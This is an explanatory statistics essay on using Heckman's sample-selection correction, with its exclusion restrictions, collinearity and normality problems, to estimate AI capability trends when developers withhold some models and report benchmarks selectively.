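Heckman studied what determines women's wages, using surveys that recorded wages only for women with jobs. In the version of his model in William Greene's *Econometrics I*, a set of lecture slides, a woman works if the wage an employer would offer her is at least her reservation wage, the lowest she would accept. Reservation wages differ between women, so no single cut-off separates the wages in the data from the missing ones. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. According to the manual entry for Stata's *heckman* command, a widely used implementation of the model, women without jobs might have better offers than women with jobs, if their reservation wages are higher still.

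Similarly, a developer deciding whether to release a model weighs the potential gains against the costs and risks, and the balance differs from model to model. It may withhold a model that would score 170 because it is too good at finding software vulnerabilities, but sell one that scores 150 because it is cheap to run.

### The selection and outcome equations

The outcome equation describes the capability score $y_i$ of every trained model, released or not:

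$$y_i = x_i'\beta + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $x_i$ holds measured characteristics such as training date and the logarithm of compute, $\beta$ holds their effects, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the score that they don't explain, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The selection equation describes the gate. The developer releases model $i$ if

$$w_i'\gamma + u_i > 0,$$

where $w_i$ holds measured influences on the decision, such as serving cost and the time since the last launch, and $u_i$ stands for all the unmeasured ones. Outsiders see whether a model came out but not how close the decision was. The scale of $u_i$ is therefore arbitrary, and analysts set its standard deviation to 1. If $u_i$ is normally distributed, the probability of release is $\Phi(w_i'\gamma)$.

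Heckman assumed that $\varepsilon_i$ and $u_i$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Greene attributes this correlation to unmeasured factors shared by the two equations. For example, an undisclosed training improvement may raise a model's score and make the developer more eager to sell it, which increases $\rho$. Undisclosed hacking ability may also raise the score but make the developer more reluctant to sell the model, which lowers $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, an ordinary regression on the released models estimates $\beta$ correctly.

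The method requires $w_i$ to be unrelated to $\varepsilon_i$, but a safety finding such as a model's result on a hacking test is clearly related to its general capability. An analyst who has such results for every model should include them in both equations. Otherwise, they remain in $u_i$ and contribute to $\rho$.

### The expected score of a released model

Because the two errors are jointly normal, we can split the unexplained part of the score into a piece that moves with the release decision and a piece that doesn't:

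$$\varepsilon_i = \rho\sigma u_i + v_i,$$

where $v_i$ has mean zero and is independent of $u_i$. A released model has $u_i > -w_i'\gamma$. This condition tells us nothing about $v_i$, which still averages zero among released models. The average of a standard normal variable above $-w_i'\gamma$ is again the inverse Mills ratio, which in this notation is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\phi(w_i'\gamma)}{\Phi(w_i'\gamma)},$$

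so

$$E[y_i \mid x_i, w_i, \text{released}] = x_i'\beta + \rho\sigma\lambda_i.$$

The expected score of a released model is its population value plus $\rho$ times $\sigma$ times the inverse Mills ratio. An ordinary regression on released models omits this product. Heckman's 1979 article is titled *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* because omitting a relevant variable is a specification error.

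Suppose the developer in the invented population releases 31% of its models and $\rho$ is 0.6. Then $w_i'\gamma$ is −0.5 and the ratio is 1.141. The bias is $0.6 \times 10 \times 1.141$, so the released average is 6.8 points too high, at 156.8. If $\rho$ is −0.6, it is 6.8 points too low, at 143.2. A sharp floor on the score itself corresponds to $\rho = 1$ and gives a bias of 11.4 points, as in the truncation formula.

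The bias also grows as the developer becomes more selective. With $\rho$ at 0.6, it is 1.7 points when the developer releases 84% of its models and 9.2 points when it releases 16%.

The spread of the released scores is a weak sign of selection. Greene's textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables* gives their variance as $\sigma^2[1-\rho^2\delta_i]$, with $\delta_i = \lambda_i(\lambda_i + w_i'\gamma)$. In the example, the standard deviation falls only from 10 to 8.6, whether $\rho$ is positive or negative. A sharp floor on the scores that passed the same share of models would cut it to 5.2.

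If every model has the same chance of release, $\lambda_i$ is the same for all of them, so this kind of selection biases the level of a trend but not its slope. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, showed this with 500 simulated cases, of which 328 passed the gate. The error correlation was −0.7, and the variable that explained the outcome had no influence on selection. Ordinary regression put the line too low but did not bias its slope.

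A trend estimated from released models is biased when the developer becomes more or less selective over time. Suppose true capability rises by 10 points in a year while the share of models released falls from 50% to 31%. The inverse Mills ratio rises from 0.80 to 1.14, so the released average gains 12.1 points if $\rho$ is 0.6 but only 7.9 if it is −0.6. If the hidden reasons for withholding models concern danger, a developer that grows more cautious will appear to progress more slowly than it does.

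The slope on compute can also be wrong when compute affects the chance of release. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability and 0.5 to the release index $w_i'\gamma$. Near a release rate of 31%, the gain among released models is about 7.8 points if $\rho$ is 0.6 and 12.2 points if $\rho$ is −0.6.

### Floors, ceilings and the sign of rho

A positive $\rho$ works like a floor gate with a blurred edge, and a negative $\rho$ like a blurred ceiling. The probability that the developer releases a model with score $y_i$ is

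$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i'\gamma + \rho z_i}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right), \qquad z_i = \frac{y_i - x_i'\beta}{\sigma}.$$

The table applies this formula to the population in which the developer releases 31% of its models.

| Capability score | Chance of release, $\rho = 0.6$ | Chance of release, $\rho = -0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 8% | 55% |
| 150 | 27% | 27% |
| 160 | 55% | 8% |
| 175 | 89% | 0.6% |

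The public will probably see the best of the 100 models, at about 175, if the correlation is positive, but almost certainly won't if it is negative. The average of the withheld models differs much less between the two cases, at 146.9 with the positive correlation and 153.1 with the negative one.

A single $\rho$ cannot describe a developer that has both kinds of gate. Such a developer is most likely to release models with middling scores, but in Heckman's model the probability of release either only rises or only falls with the score. Pooling companies or periods causes a similar problem. Meta's doubts about Behemoth suggest a positive correlation and Anthropic's worries about Mythos Preview suggest a negative one, so an estimate of $\rho$ from both companies' models could be near zero even though each company's releases were strongly selected.

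The sign of $\rho$ also refers only to what the measured characteristics leave unexplained. *Limited Dependent Variables* gives an example from German health insurance in which the unmeasured reasons for having public insurance and for visiting a doctor had an estimated correlation of −0.93. The simple correlation between having the insurance and visiting a doctor was 0.12. Similarly, a developer might release mostly its high-compute models, which outscore the others, but withhold those that turn out unexpectedly capable for their compute. Its released models would be better on average than its withheld ones, even though $\rho$ would be negative.

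### The two steps

In the first step, the analyst fits a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to data on all trained models, released or not. The probit assumes that model $i$ is released with probability $\Phi(w_i'\gamma)$, and the analyst chooses the $\gamma$ that makes the observed pattern of releases most probable. The analyst then calculates the estimated ratio $\hat\lambda_i$ for each released model.

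The second step is an ordinary regression on the released models alone, with $\hat\lambda_i$ added to the explanatory variables. The coefficient on $\hat\lambda_i$ estimates $\rho\sigma$, and the other coefficients estimate $\beta$. To estimate the average over all trained models, the analyst calculates $x_i'\hat\beta$ for each of them, including the unreleased ones, and takes the mean.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 models finished training when the developer had plenty of hardware for serving customers, and 50 when hardware was scarce. Hardware supply affected release but not capability. The developer released 25 models from the first group and 8 from the second, and $\rho$ is 0.6.

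| Hardware supply | Trained | Released | Inverse Mills ratio | Expected average released score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 25 | 0.80 | 154.8 |
| Scarce | 50 | 8 | 1.52 | 159.1 |

The average score rises by 4.3 points while the ratio rises by 0.72, so the slope, $\rho\sigma$, is about 6. Extending the line back to a ratio of zero, where release would be certain and selection would have no effect, gives an average of 150, compared with the plain average of 155.8 for the 33 released scores.

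The calculation works because the chance of release varied for a reason unrelated to capability. A variable like hardware supply provides an exclusion restriction, and the method is fragile without one. If every model had the same 31% chance of release, the inverse Mills ratio would be constant, and its effect could not be separated from the regression's intercept.

Fictional data from Stata's manual show the size of the correction in a larger sample. Of 2,000 women, 1,343 work, and their hourly wages average 23.7. Putting the average education and age of all 2,000 women into the corrected wage equation gives about 21.2, so the observed average is about 12% too high.

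An alternative to the two-step is to give more weight to the kinds of model that are rarely released, but this works only if the measured characteristics account for the whole link between release and capability. If they don't, the released low-compute models, for example, may differ from the unreleased ones in unmeasured ways, and weighting them more heavily doesn't correct for that. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two approaches on simulated data with an error correlation of 0.9. In regions where selection was unlikely, intervals that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so 43% of the time with weighting, even though the weights used the exact selection probabilities. Heckman's two-step, with an exclusion restriction available, reached 89%.

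### Standard errors and small samples

A regression program's default standard errors are wrong for the second step, for two reasons. The variation around the line differs between models because $\delta_i$ differs. The ratios are also estimates, and an error in $\hat\gamma$ affects all of them at once. Heckman derived a formula that accounts for both, and statistical packages include it. An analyst can instead use the bootstrap, which repeats both steps on many random resamples of the trained models and measures how much the estimates vary.

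In the hardware example, the ordinary standard error of the corrected mean is about 5.0 points and the proper one is about 5.3. Both are nearly as large as the 5.8-point bias that the correction removes, so with 100 trained models the correction improves accuracy only a little. With 1,000 trained models in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points, while the bias of the plain average would stay at 5.8.

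The two-step estimator is consistent but biased in small samples. The second step would be right on average at any sample size if the analyst knew the true ratios, but they come from an estimated probit. The corrected mean is a curved function of the ratios, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. In the hardware example, this makes the corrected mean about half a point too low on average. With 1,000 trained models, the bias is about a tenth as large, and it disappears only in the limit.

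Half a point matters little beside a standard error of 5.3, and random error is usually the bigger problem in small samples. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, cite a study by Stolzenberg and Relles which found that, with samples of 50, the correction may not estimate slopes more accurately than ordinary regression, even when the normality assumption holds. Most AI developers have released fewer than 50 models worth comparing. The correction's precision depends on how well the probit predicts release, because better prediction spreads the ratios further apart.

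### Estimating both equations at once

The alternative to two steps is to estimate every parameter together by maximum likelihood. A released model contributes the probability density of its score times the probability of release given that score. A withheld model contributes only its probability of being withheld. The log-likelihood is

$$\log L = \sum_{\text{released}} \left[\log\phi(z_i) - \log\sigma + \log\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i'\gamma+\rho z_i}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)\right] + \sum_{\text{withheld}} \log\Phi(-w_i'\gamma).$$

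Heckman recommended the two-step for exploratory work and as a starting point for maximum likelihood, partly because of computing costs. According to Toomet and Henningsen, the two-step cost him $15 in 1976 and full maximum likelihood $700. The cost no longer matters, and maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently if its assumptions hold. It also keeps $\rho$ between −1 and 1, whereas the two-step estimates $\rho$ by dividing the coefficient on the inverse Mills ratio by an estimate of $\sigma$, which can give a value outside that range.

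The two-step makes weaker assumptions than the joint likelihood, which needs the two errors to be jointly normal. Winship and Mare explain that the two-step needs $u_i$ to be normal and the average of $\varepsilon_i$ to change linearly with $u_i$, but the scores need not be normal. The two methods agree closely when the data suit the model, so a large disagreement is a reason to distrust both. They agreed on Stata's fictional wage data, where the joint method estimated $\rho$ at 0.70 and the two-step at 0.67.

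Real data can also show almost no selection. *Limited Dependent Variables* applies both methods to the 753 women from the earlier tobit example. The two-step put the error correlation $\rho$ at 0.05 and the joint method at 0.03, with a standard error of 0.18. The two-step changed the estimated effect of a year of education on the logarithm of wages from 0.107 to 0.109, whereas the tobit model had raised its estimate by a third. The results differ partly because this example uses the logarithm of wages, but the tobit model's single-variable assumption also amounts to setting $\rho$ to 1. Both estimates of $\rho$ are far below 1, although the standard error leaves room for moderate selection in either direction.

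The derivation above applies to a score that depends linearly on its explanatory variables, but analysts sometimes wrongly add the inverse Mills ratio to other statistical models. For example, if the outcome is whether an AI model can complete a particular hacking task, the ratio does not belong in the formula for the probability of success. Greene advises building the joint likelihood for such outcomes from first principles. For a pass-or-fail result, this leads to two linked probits, one for release and one for success.

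### Records of the models that stayed inside

The probit step needs a list of all trained models, including the unreleased ones, with the same characteristics recorded for each. It does not need the unreleased models' scores. A table of 100 models listing training date, compute, serving cost and release status would be enough to begin. The table should also include the time since each model finished training, because a model that finished last month may simply not have been released yet.

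Public data do not contain such a table, because a model that its developer never mentions has no row. Howe was able to fit Heckman's model to public benchmark results because the missing scores there appear as blank cells in a table of models and benchmarks, which show which model has no reported score on which test. Even with the blanks recorded, the estimated $\rho$ went to 1 or −1 in 8 of Howe's 13 fits, because nothing in the data could serve as an exclusion restriction.

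A partial list of withheld models can make the correction too small. Suppose the developer released 31 models and disclosed only 35 of the 69 it withheld. The release rate would appear to be 47% instead of 31%, and the inverse Mills ratio would be 0.85 instead of 1.14. Even an analyst who knew that $\rho\sigma$ was 6 would subtract 5.1 points from the released average instead of 6.8. The error is worse if the developer discloses its most impressive unreleased models, because the probit would then also give wrong estimates of which characteristics lead to release.

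Because the method has two steps, an evaluator with access to internal records could run the probit and publish only the estimated ratio for each released model. Outsiders could then run the regression without learning anything specific about the unreleased models. They would still need the evaluator's estimate of the uncertainty in the ratios. To estimate the average across all trained models, they would also need those models' average characteristics.

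### The likelihood without those records

*Correcting for Truncation Bias Caused by a Latent Truncation Variable* (Bloom and Killingsworth 1984; published in the *Journal of Econometrics*, 1985) addresses the case where no such records exist. In this case, which describes most public data on AI models, the analyst sees a unit's score and characteristics only if an unobserved variable exceeds zero, and knows nothing about the other units.

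The analyst cannot run a probit, because every model in the data is a released one. Bloom and Killingsworth used maximum likelihood instead. With no withheld models to include, the analyst divides each released model's contribution by its overall probability of release, as in the truncated likelihood. The same characteristics $x_i$ now appear in both equations:

$$\log L = \sum_{\text{released}} \left[\log\phi(z_i) - \log\sigma + \log\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_i'\gamma+\rho z_i}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right) - \log\Phi(x_i'\gamma)\right].$$

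As $\rho$ approaches 1, the release probability becomes a sharp floor, and the expression reduces to the truncated likelihood with an unknown floor. If $\rho$ is zero, the last two terms cancel, so the scores contain no information about the share of models released.

Each term in the sum is the log density of an extended skew-normal distribution, as Azzalini, Kim and Kim (2016) show in *Sample selection models for discrete and other non-Gaussian response variables*. This density is a bell curve multiplied by a smooth S-shaped curve and rescaled. The S-shaped curve gives the probability of release at each score. It skews the bell curve in a direction and by an amount that depend on $\rho$. Copas and Li noticed the connection in 1997 for the special case in which half the population passes.

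For models with the same measured characteristics, the estimate of $\rho$ therefore comes entirely from how far the released scores depart from a bell curve. That departure is usually tiny. In the example with 31% released and $\rho$ at 0.6, the released scores have a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of only 0.056, compared with zero for a bell curve. In a sample of 31, the standard error of the measured skewness is about 0.44. An analyst would need about 7,800 released models before a skewness of 0.056 was two standard errors above zero.

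Three very different developers could publish scores that are almost impossible to tell apart:

| Average of all trained models | Standard deviation | Share released | $\rho$ | Average released score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150.0 | 10.0 | 31% | 0.6 | 156.8 |
| 156.8 | 8.6 | 100% | – | 156.8 |
| 163.7 | 10.0 | 31% | −0.6 | 156.8 |

In all three cases, the released scores have the same average and standard deviation, and differ only in their slight skewness. Yet the true averages span almost 14 points.

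Characteristics such as date and compute add some information, because the bias term $\rho\sigma\lambda_i$ varies nonlinearly with the chance of release. An analyst who assumes that capability rises linearly with log compute can attribute any curvature in the released scores to the gate. But the bias term is close to linear over most of the range, and a real change in the returns to compute would look the same.

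Strong selection is easier to detect. With $\rho$ at 0.9, the skewness is 0.46, and about 115 released models would be enough to detect it, but not to establish that a gate caused it. Azzalini and colleagues write the density of the observed scores as the density of all scores times the probability of release at each score, rescaled, and either factor can be chosen independently of the other. As with a sharp floor, a developer that releases everything could therefore publish the same scores as one that withholds its weaker models, and the method of Bloom and Killingsworth would correct both sets by the same amount.

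## What the Heckman correction needs, and what happens without it

An analyst with records of every trained model, released or not, can carry out both steps of the Heckman method. A reliable estimate also requires an exclusion restriction, which is a variable, such as hardware supply, that affects release but not capability. Without one, the method still produces an estimate, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed.

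### Why the correction term must vary on its own

The second step regresses released scores on the predictors of capability and on the inverse Mills ratio. A regression can separate the effects of two variables only if they vary separately. If training compute is the only measured influence on both capability and release, the ratio is a function of compute, and the regression can separate their effects only to the extent that this function is curved.

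The curvature is slight. The table compares the ratio at five evenly spaced values of the release index $w_i'\gamma$ with the best-fitting straight line.

| Release index | Chance of release | Inverse Mills ratio | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 1.525 | 1.474 |
| −0.5 | 31% | 1.141 | 1.163 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.798 | 0.852 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.509 | 0.541 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.288 | 0.231 |

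The ratio and the index have a correlation of about −0.995. When two predictors have correlation $r$, the standard error of each coefficient is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Here that factor is roughly ten.

With $\rho\sigma$ at 6 points, as in the earlier examples, the gap between the curve and the line is at most a third of a point of capability. The analyst has to detect it among scores that vary by almost 9 points for other reasons. If the developer's gate were unrelated to capability but the returns to compute had a bend of the same size, the two-step would estimate $\rho\sigma$ at 6 and lower the estimated average by about 5 points, even though no correction was needed.

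A wider range of release chances reveals more of the curve. With five index values spread from −3 to 3, the correlation weakens to −0.96 and the standard error grows only 3.5-fold. But a model with an index of −3 has about one chance in 740 of being released, so hardly any such models would appear in the regression. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) describes how this problem affected research on criminal sentencing, where sentence lengths exist only for offenders who went to prison. In two studies the correction term had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the severity of the crime, and the researchers could estimate the model only by dropping severity from the equation for sentence length.

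*Examining the Influence of Regressor Distributions and Exclusion Restrictions on Heckman Selection* (Honny and Chung, 2025) measured the resulting error in simulations with 1,000 units, an error correlation of 0.5 and a true slope of 1. The next table gives the results for a predictor spread evenly over a narrow range (0 to 3) or a wide one (0 to 10). The typical error is the square root of the average squared error of the estimated slope.

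| Share withheld | Correlation, narrow range | Typical error | Correlation, wide range | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.921 | 0.09 | −0.701 | 0.01 |
| 50% | −0.991 | 0.34 | −0.938 | 0.04 |
| 70% | −0.997 | 0.92 | −0.986 | 0.13 |
| 90% | −0.999 | 4.38 | −0.999 | 1.47 |

Part of the improvement on the right is unrelated to selection, because any slope is easier to estimate from widely spread data. But the narrow columns apply to a developer that withholds 70% of its models and trains them all with similar amounts of compute, and the typical error there is about as large as the slope.

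An exclusion restriction lets the ratio vary while compute stays the same. Honny and Chung found that a medium-strength restriction kept the correlation weaker than −0.90 in nearly all their setups, and a strong one kept it weaker than −0.85. By the formula above, the standard error is then about twice what it would be with uncorrelated predictors, instead of ten times.

### Choosing between a biased estimate and a noisy one

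Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed Monte Carlo studies, which test estimators on simulated data whose true values are known. He recommends checking for collinearity before choosing an estimator. If there is none, estimating both equations together by maximum likelihood is preferable, although the two-step method also gives reasonable results. If collinearity is a problem, ordinary regression on the selected sample is the most robust of the simple methods.

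That last recommendation makes sense even though ordinary regression ignores the selection, because a correction can add more error than it removes. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability and 1 to the release index, nothing else measurable affects release, and 30 released models are spread evenly over the five index values in the first table. An ordinary regression finds a slope of about 6.3 points, with a standard error of 2.3. The two-step estimate is centred near the true slope of 10, but its standard error is about 22, so a single estimate could easily be −10 or 30. Even ignoring the errors in the probit, the correction becomes more accurate than ordinary regression only above roughly 1,100 released models.

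To check for collinearity, many researchers calculate a condition number, which rises as predictors come closer to duplicating each other, and treat values above 20 as a warning. Honny and Chung found this threshold too rigid. One of their setups had a condition number of 19.5 and a typical error of 0.12, while another had a condition number of 22 and a typical error of only 0.06. An analyst with AI data would do better to test the planned correction on a simulated population with the same number of models and spread of compute.

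Researchers have often used the correction without an exclusion restriction. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, found that only 54 of 165 relevant papers in leading journals on business strategy and organisations claimed to have a valid one. Bushway and colleagues found four potentially valid cases among 25 articles in the journal *Criminology*.

They also criticise the common practice of running the regression with and without the correction and concluding from similar results that selection doesn't matter. That comparison is informative only if the correction worked. According to *On Testing Sample Selection Bias Under the Multicollinearity Problem*, the standard test on the ratio's coefficient has very little power under severe collinearity, so it will usually miss real selection. If an analyst adds the ratio to a regression on 30 AI models and finds no significant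 effect, the release gate may still have a large effect.

### Errors that do not follow a bell curve

The formula for the inverse Mills ratio comes from the assumption that $u_i$, the unmeasured influences on release, follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that $u_i$ is equally likely to take any value between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives it the same standard deviation of 1. The average of $u_i$ among released models is then

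$$E[u_i \mid \text{released}] = \frac{1.73 - w_i'\gamma}{2},$$

which is exactly a straight line. If compute is the only predictor, the average released score also follows a straight line in compute, however strong the selection. Even with an unlimited sample, the regression would attribute that whole line to compute and give the inverse Mills ratio a coefficient of zero. The analyst would find no selection at all.

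With an exclusion restriction, wrongly assuming that $u_i$ follows a bell curve does little harm. In the hardware example, the flat distribution of $u_i$ would give released models an average of 155.2 when hardware was plentiful and 158.7 when it was scarce. An analyst who assumed a bell curve would correct the overall average of released models from about 156 to 151.3, compared with a true average of 150.

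The error can also go the other way. *On Testing Sample Selection Bias Under the Multicollinearity Problem* reports that maximum likelihood can mistake non-normal errors for severe selection bias. AI capability scores could well have non-normal errors. For example, a few failed training runs among many successful ones would give the distribution a long lower tail.

Semiparametric methods drop the bell curve. They replace $\rho\sigma\lambda_i$ with an unknown smooth function of the probability of release, $g(p_i)$, and estimate its shape from the data:

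$$E[y_i \mid x_i, \text{released}] = \alpha + x_i'\beta + g(p_i).$$

Gary Chamberlain proved in 1986 that the slopes $\beta$ are not identified in such a model if release depends on a linear index and there are no further restrictions. Pan and Zhang (2024) explain why in *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions*. If $g$ can have any shape, it can be a straight line in the index, which makes it an exact linear combination of the predictors. An exclusion restriction solves this problem for the slopes.

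Estimating the correction $g$ without assuming a formula for it does not recover the average capability of all trained models. Adding 5 points to the intercept $\alpha$ and subtracting 5 from $g$ leaves every expected released score unchanged, so we cannot determine the level of capability from the data. The Heckman method can determine it only because the normal formula specifies the level of the correction as well as its shape.

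One way to recover the level is to use models that were almost certain to be released, because selection barely biases their average score. Econometricians call this identification at infinity, since the probability of release approaches 1 only as the index grows without limit. With $\rho\sigma$ at 6, the average score of models with a 50% chance of release is 4.8 points too high. At 95% the bias is 0.7 points, and at 99% it is 0.2.

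Such models are scarce, and the estimate has to rely on them alone. If only five had a release chance of 95%, their average would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. To reduce the remaining bias as the sample grows, the analyst has to keep raising the cut-off, which discards most of the new data. Pan and Zhang note that these estimators therefore converge more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. The models a developer is sure to release may also be unusual. They are probably small updates to existing products, and they provide little evidence about frontier models unless something other than capability made their release certain.

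*Rate-Optimal Estimation of the Intercept in a Semiparametric Sample-Selection Model* (2017) compared several estimators of the level in simulations. With normal errors, Heckman's two-step was about as accurate as the specialised estimator that the paper proposes. In a second set with non-normal errors, the two-step's error shrank more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ when $\rho$ was above zero. Semiparametric methods therefore mainly protect against wrongly assuming normal errors.

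#### Using a curved release rule instead

Some recent methods need no exclusion restriction if the chance of release varies nonlinearly enough with the observed variables. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable*, observe that two units with the same chance of selection have the same selection bias. Suppose a developer is most likely to release mid-sized models, so that a small model and one with 100 times its compute both have a 50% chance of release. If the released averages at those two sizes are 145 and 165, the biases cancel in the 20-point difference, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points.

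Kim and Lee tested the idea on simulated samples of 5,000 with normal errors. When the chance of selection rose and then fell, their estimator had a typical error of 0.083, compared with 0.109 for Heckman's method by maximum likelihood and 0.524 for ordinary regression. When the chance only rose, their estimator's typical error was 0.354, compared with 0.059 for Heckman's method. With two or more continuous predictors, such as compute and training date, the chance of release doesn't have to rise and then fall, but the predictors' effects on it must not be in a fixed proportion to each other.

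The method's weak point for AI is its assumption that models with equal chances of release have equal selection bias. A developer may withhold small models because they turned out weak and large ones because they turned out dangerous. If $\rho\sigma$ is 6 for the small models and −6 for the large ones, the released averages are 4.8 points too high for small models and 4.8 too low for large ones. The estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute would be 5.2 points instead of 10. The method also requires capability to be linear in the predictors. Kim and Lee state that it does not identify the intercept, so it could at best correct a trend. An analyst who accepts none of these assumptions can still calculate a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

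### Howe's test with and without an exclusion restriction

Howe, whose comparison of the two-step with reweighting appeared above, also measured what happens when the exclusion restriction is missing. He generated 2,000 units at a time. Each had a predictor $x$ between −3 and 3 and an outcome

$$y = \sin(1.5x) + 0.5x + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of selection fell from about 95% at low $x$ to 5% at high $x$, and half of all units were selected. In one version, a random variable $z$ also affected selection but not the outcome. In the other version, it had no effect on either. Howe fitted neural networks to the selected units and checked their 90% prediction intervals in the region where the chance of selection was 30% or less. The table shows how often the intervals contained the truth when the error correlation was 0.9.

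| Method | With exclusion restriction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Heckman two-step | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Maximum likelihood | 89.1% | 84.7% |

Without $z$, the maximum likelihood intervals contained the truth 84.7% of the time, mostly because they were very wide. The predictions were still 0.58 too high on average, more than one standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, and the estimated error correlation was 0.14 instead of 0.9. The two-step estimator had narrower intervals, and its bias was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when $z$ was available.

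With $z$ available, reweighting gave 43.1%, which was worse than no correction. A unit with a 5% chance of selection is selected only if $u$ is above 1.64, and then $u$ averages about 2.1. With an error correlation of 0.9, its outcome is also far above normal for its $x$. Reweighting counts such a unit 20 times as heavily as one certain to be selected, so the least typical data get the most weight. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in credit scoring, where a loan officer may override an applicant's score for an unrecorded reason. An AI company's executives can override a release rule in the same way.

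Howe's exclusion restriction was strong. A typical change in $z$ moved the selection index as much as a typical change in all the unmeasured influences together. The errors were also normal, as the method assumes. The 88.9% is therefore close to a best case. The result was less clear-cut on real data about California house prices and wine quality, from which Howe removed half the units by a known rule. The two-step had the best-calibrated intervals of any practical method in the under-sampled regions, but no method reached 90% coverage there.

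Flexible outcome models make the correction harder. In tuning runs with a true correlation of 0.8, Howe's network fitted the selection effect as part of the outcome curve and estimated $\rho$ at 0.16. He prevented this by holding $\rho$ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 rounds of training, which works only when $z$ is available to separate the two effects afterwards. Letting the AI capability trend bend, as Epoch AI did with its two joined lines, can cause a similar problem, because the bend can fit the curvature that a Heckman correction without $z$ needs to detect selection.

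### The choice of benchmarks as a second filter

Howe also fitted Heckman's model to public benchmark results from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from machine-learning papers until it closed in 2025. For each task he took the eight most-reported datasets, with the score as the outcome and whether it was reported as the selection variable. Eight of the 13 fits ended at an error correlation of 1 or −1, and the estimates from the other five differed in sign. One pair of image-recognition datasets gave 0.87, and machine translation gave −0.90.

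These fits concern which benchmarks researchers report for models they have already released, so they contain no information about models that failed a release gate. Both release and benchmark selection affect which scores are published, and they can bias capability estimates in opposite directions. For instance, a safety gate may hide a developer's most capable models while the developer's marketing staff choose the most flattering benchmarks for the rest.

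Developers are very selective about which benchmarks they highlight. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 major developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% in only one release. The most common, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

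These figures somewhat overstate the gaps in public knowledge, because Baack and colleagues left out technical reports and model cards (documents that describe a model's tests and limits), where developers often publish more scores. They also counted only benchmarks that developers chose to highlight, so the data don't show how many others the developers ran.

Selective reporting can bias capability estimates even if every score is accurate. Suppose a model is better at some subjects than others, so its ability on individual benchmarks varies around its general capability with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer runs 20 benchmarks and reports the best 10, the reported scores will average about 3 points above the model's general capability. An index that adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty won't remove this error, because the chosen benchmarks suit this model in particular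 and aren't easier in general.

Analysts are better placed to deal with this filter than with a release gate. They can see which results are missing, and can often run those tests themselves once a model is on sale. Howe suggests page limits at publication venues and dataset release dates as possible exclusion restrictions. A developer cannot report results on a benchmark that did not exist when it announced its model, and 28.1% of the benchmarks in Benchmarking-Cultures-25 first appeared in 2025. An analyst using these dates would still have to account for rising capability, because models announced before a new benchmark are also older.

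### Candidates for model release

A variable used as an exclusion restriction must noticeably shift the chance of release and be unrelated to capability once the analyst has accounted for compute, date and any other measured predictors. The analyst can check the first condition with the probit, which shows how well the variable predicts release. The second requires an argument about how developers work. Bushway and colleagues write that researchers must justify this choice on substantive grounds, and warn that leaving a variable out of the outcome equation doesn't help if it clearly belongs there. The economist Crépon has developed a statistical test of exclusion restrictions, but it works "at infinity", meaning that it relies on units that were almost certain to be selected.

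Serving capacity, the hardware available to run models for customers, probably passes the first test. A developer short of chips has good reason to hold back a model that needs many of them per answer. The second test is harder to pass, because the same chips can usually train models. Capacity may be scarce because a developer is using its hardware for large experiments, which could make the models from that period better. A developer that expects a strong model may also buy capacity in advance.

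A small violation can cause a large error in the corrected estimate. In the hardware example, suppose that models trained during the shortage were 2 points better than the others. The true average over all 100 models would be 151, but the corrected estimate would be 147.8, because the analyst would attribute the extra 2 points to selection and extrapolate from them. If the difference were more than about 3 points, the corrected estimate would be further from the truth than the plain average of the released scores.

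The most convincing version would be an unexpected change in capacity after training had finished, such as a construction delay at a data centre, because it couldn't have affected how good the model was. But one delay affects every model waiting for release at the time, and a developer may have had only two or three such episodes. The effect of capacity would then be mixed up with the effects of anything else that changed between those periods, such as safety policy or management.

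A rival's launch date may well change release decisions, but its effect probably depends on the capability of the developer's model. If a competitor launches a model that scores 160, a developer might shelve one that scores 155 and hurry to release one that scores 170. The launch has then moved the developer's floor gate, whereas the Heckman model assumes that it shifts the release index equally for all models with the same measured characteristics. Rivals may also launch early because they have heard that a strong model is coming. And if a developer rushes its response, it may cut short the final stages of training, in which case the rival's launch would directly affect the released model's capability.

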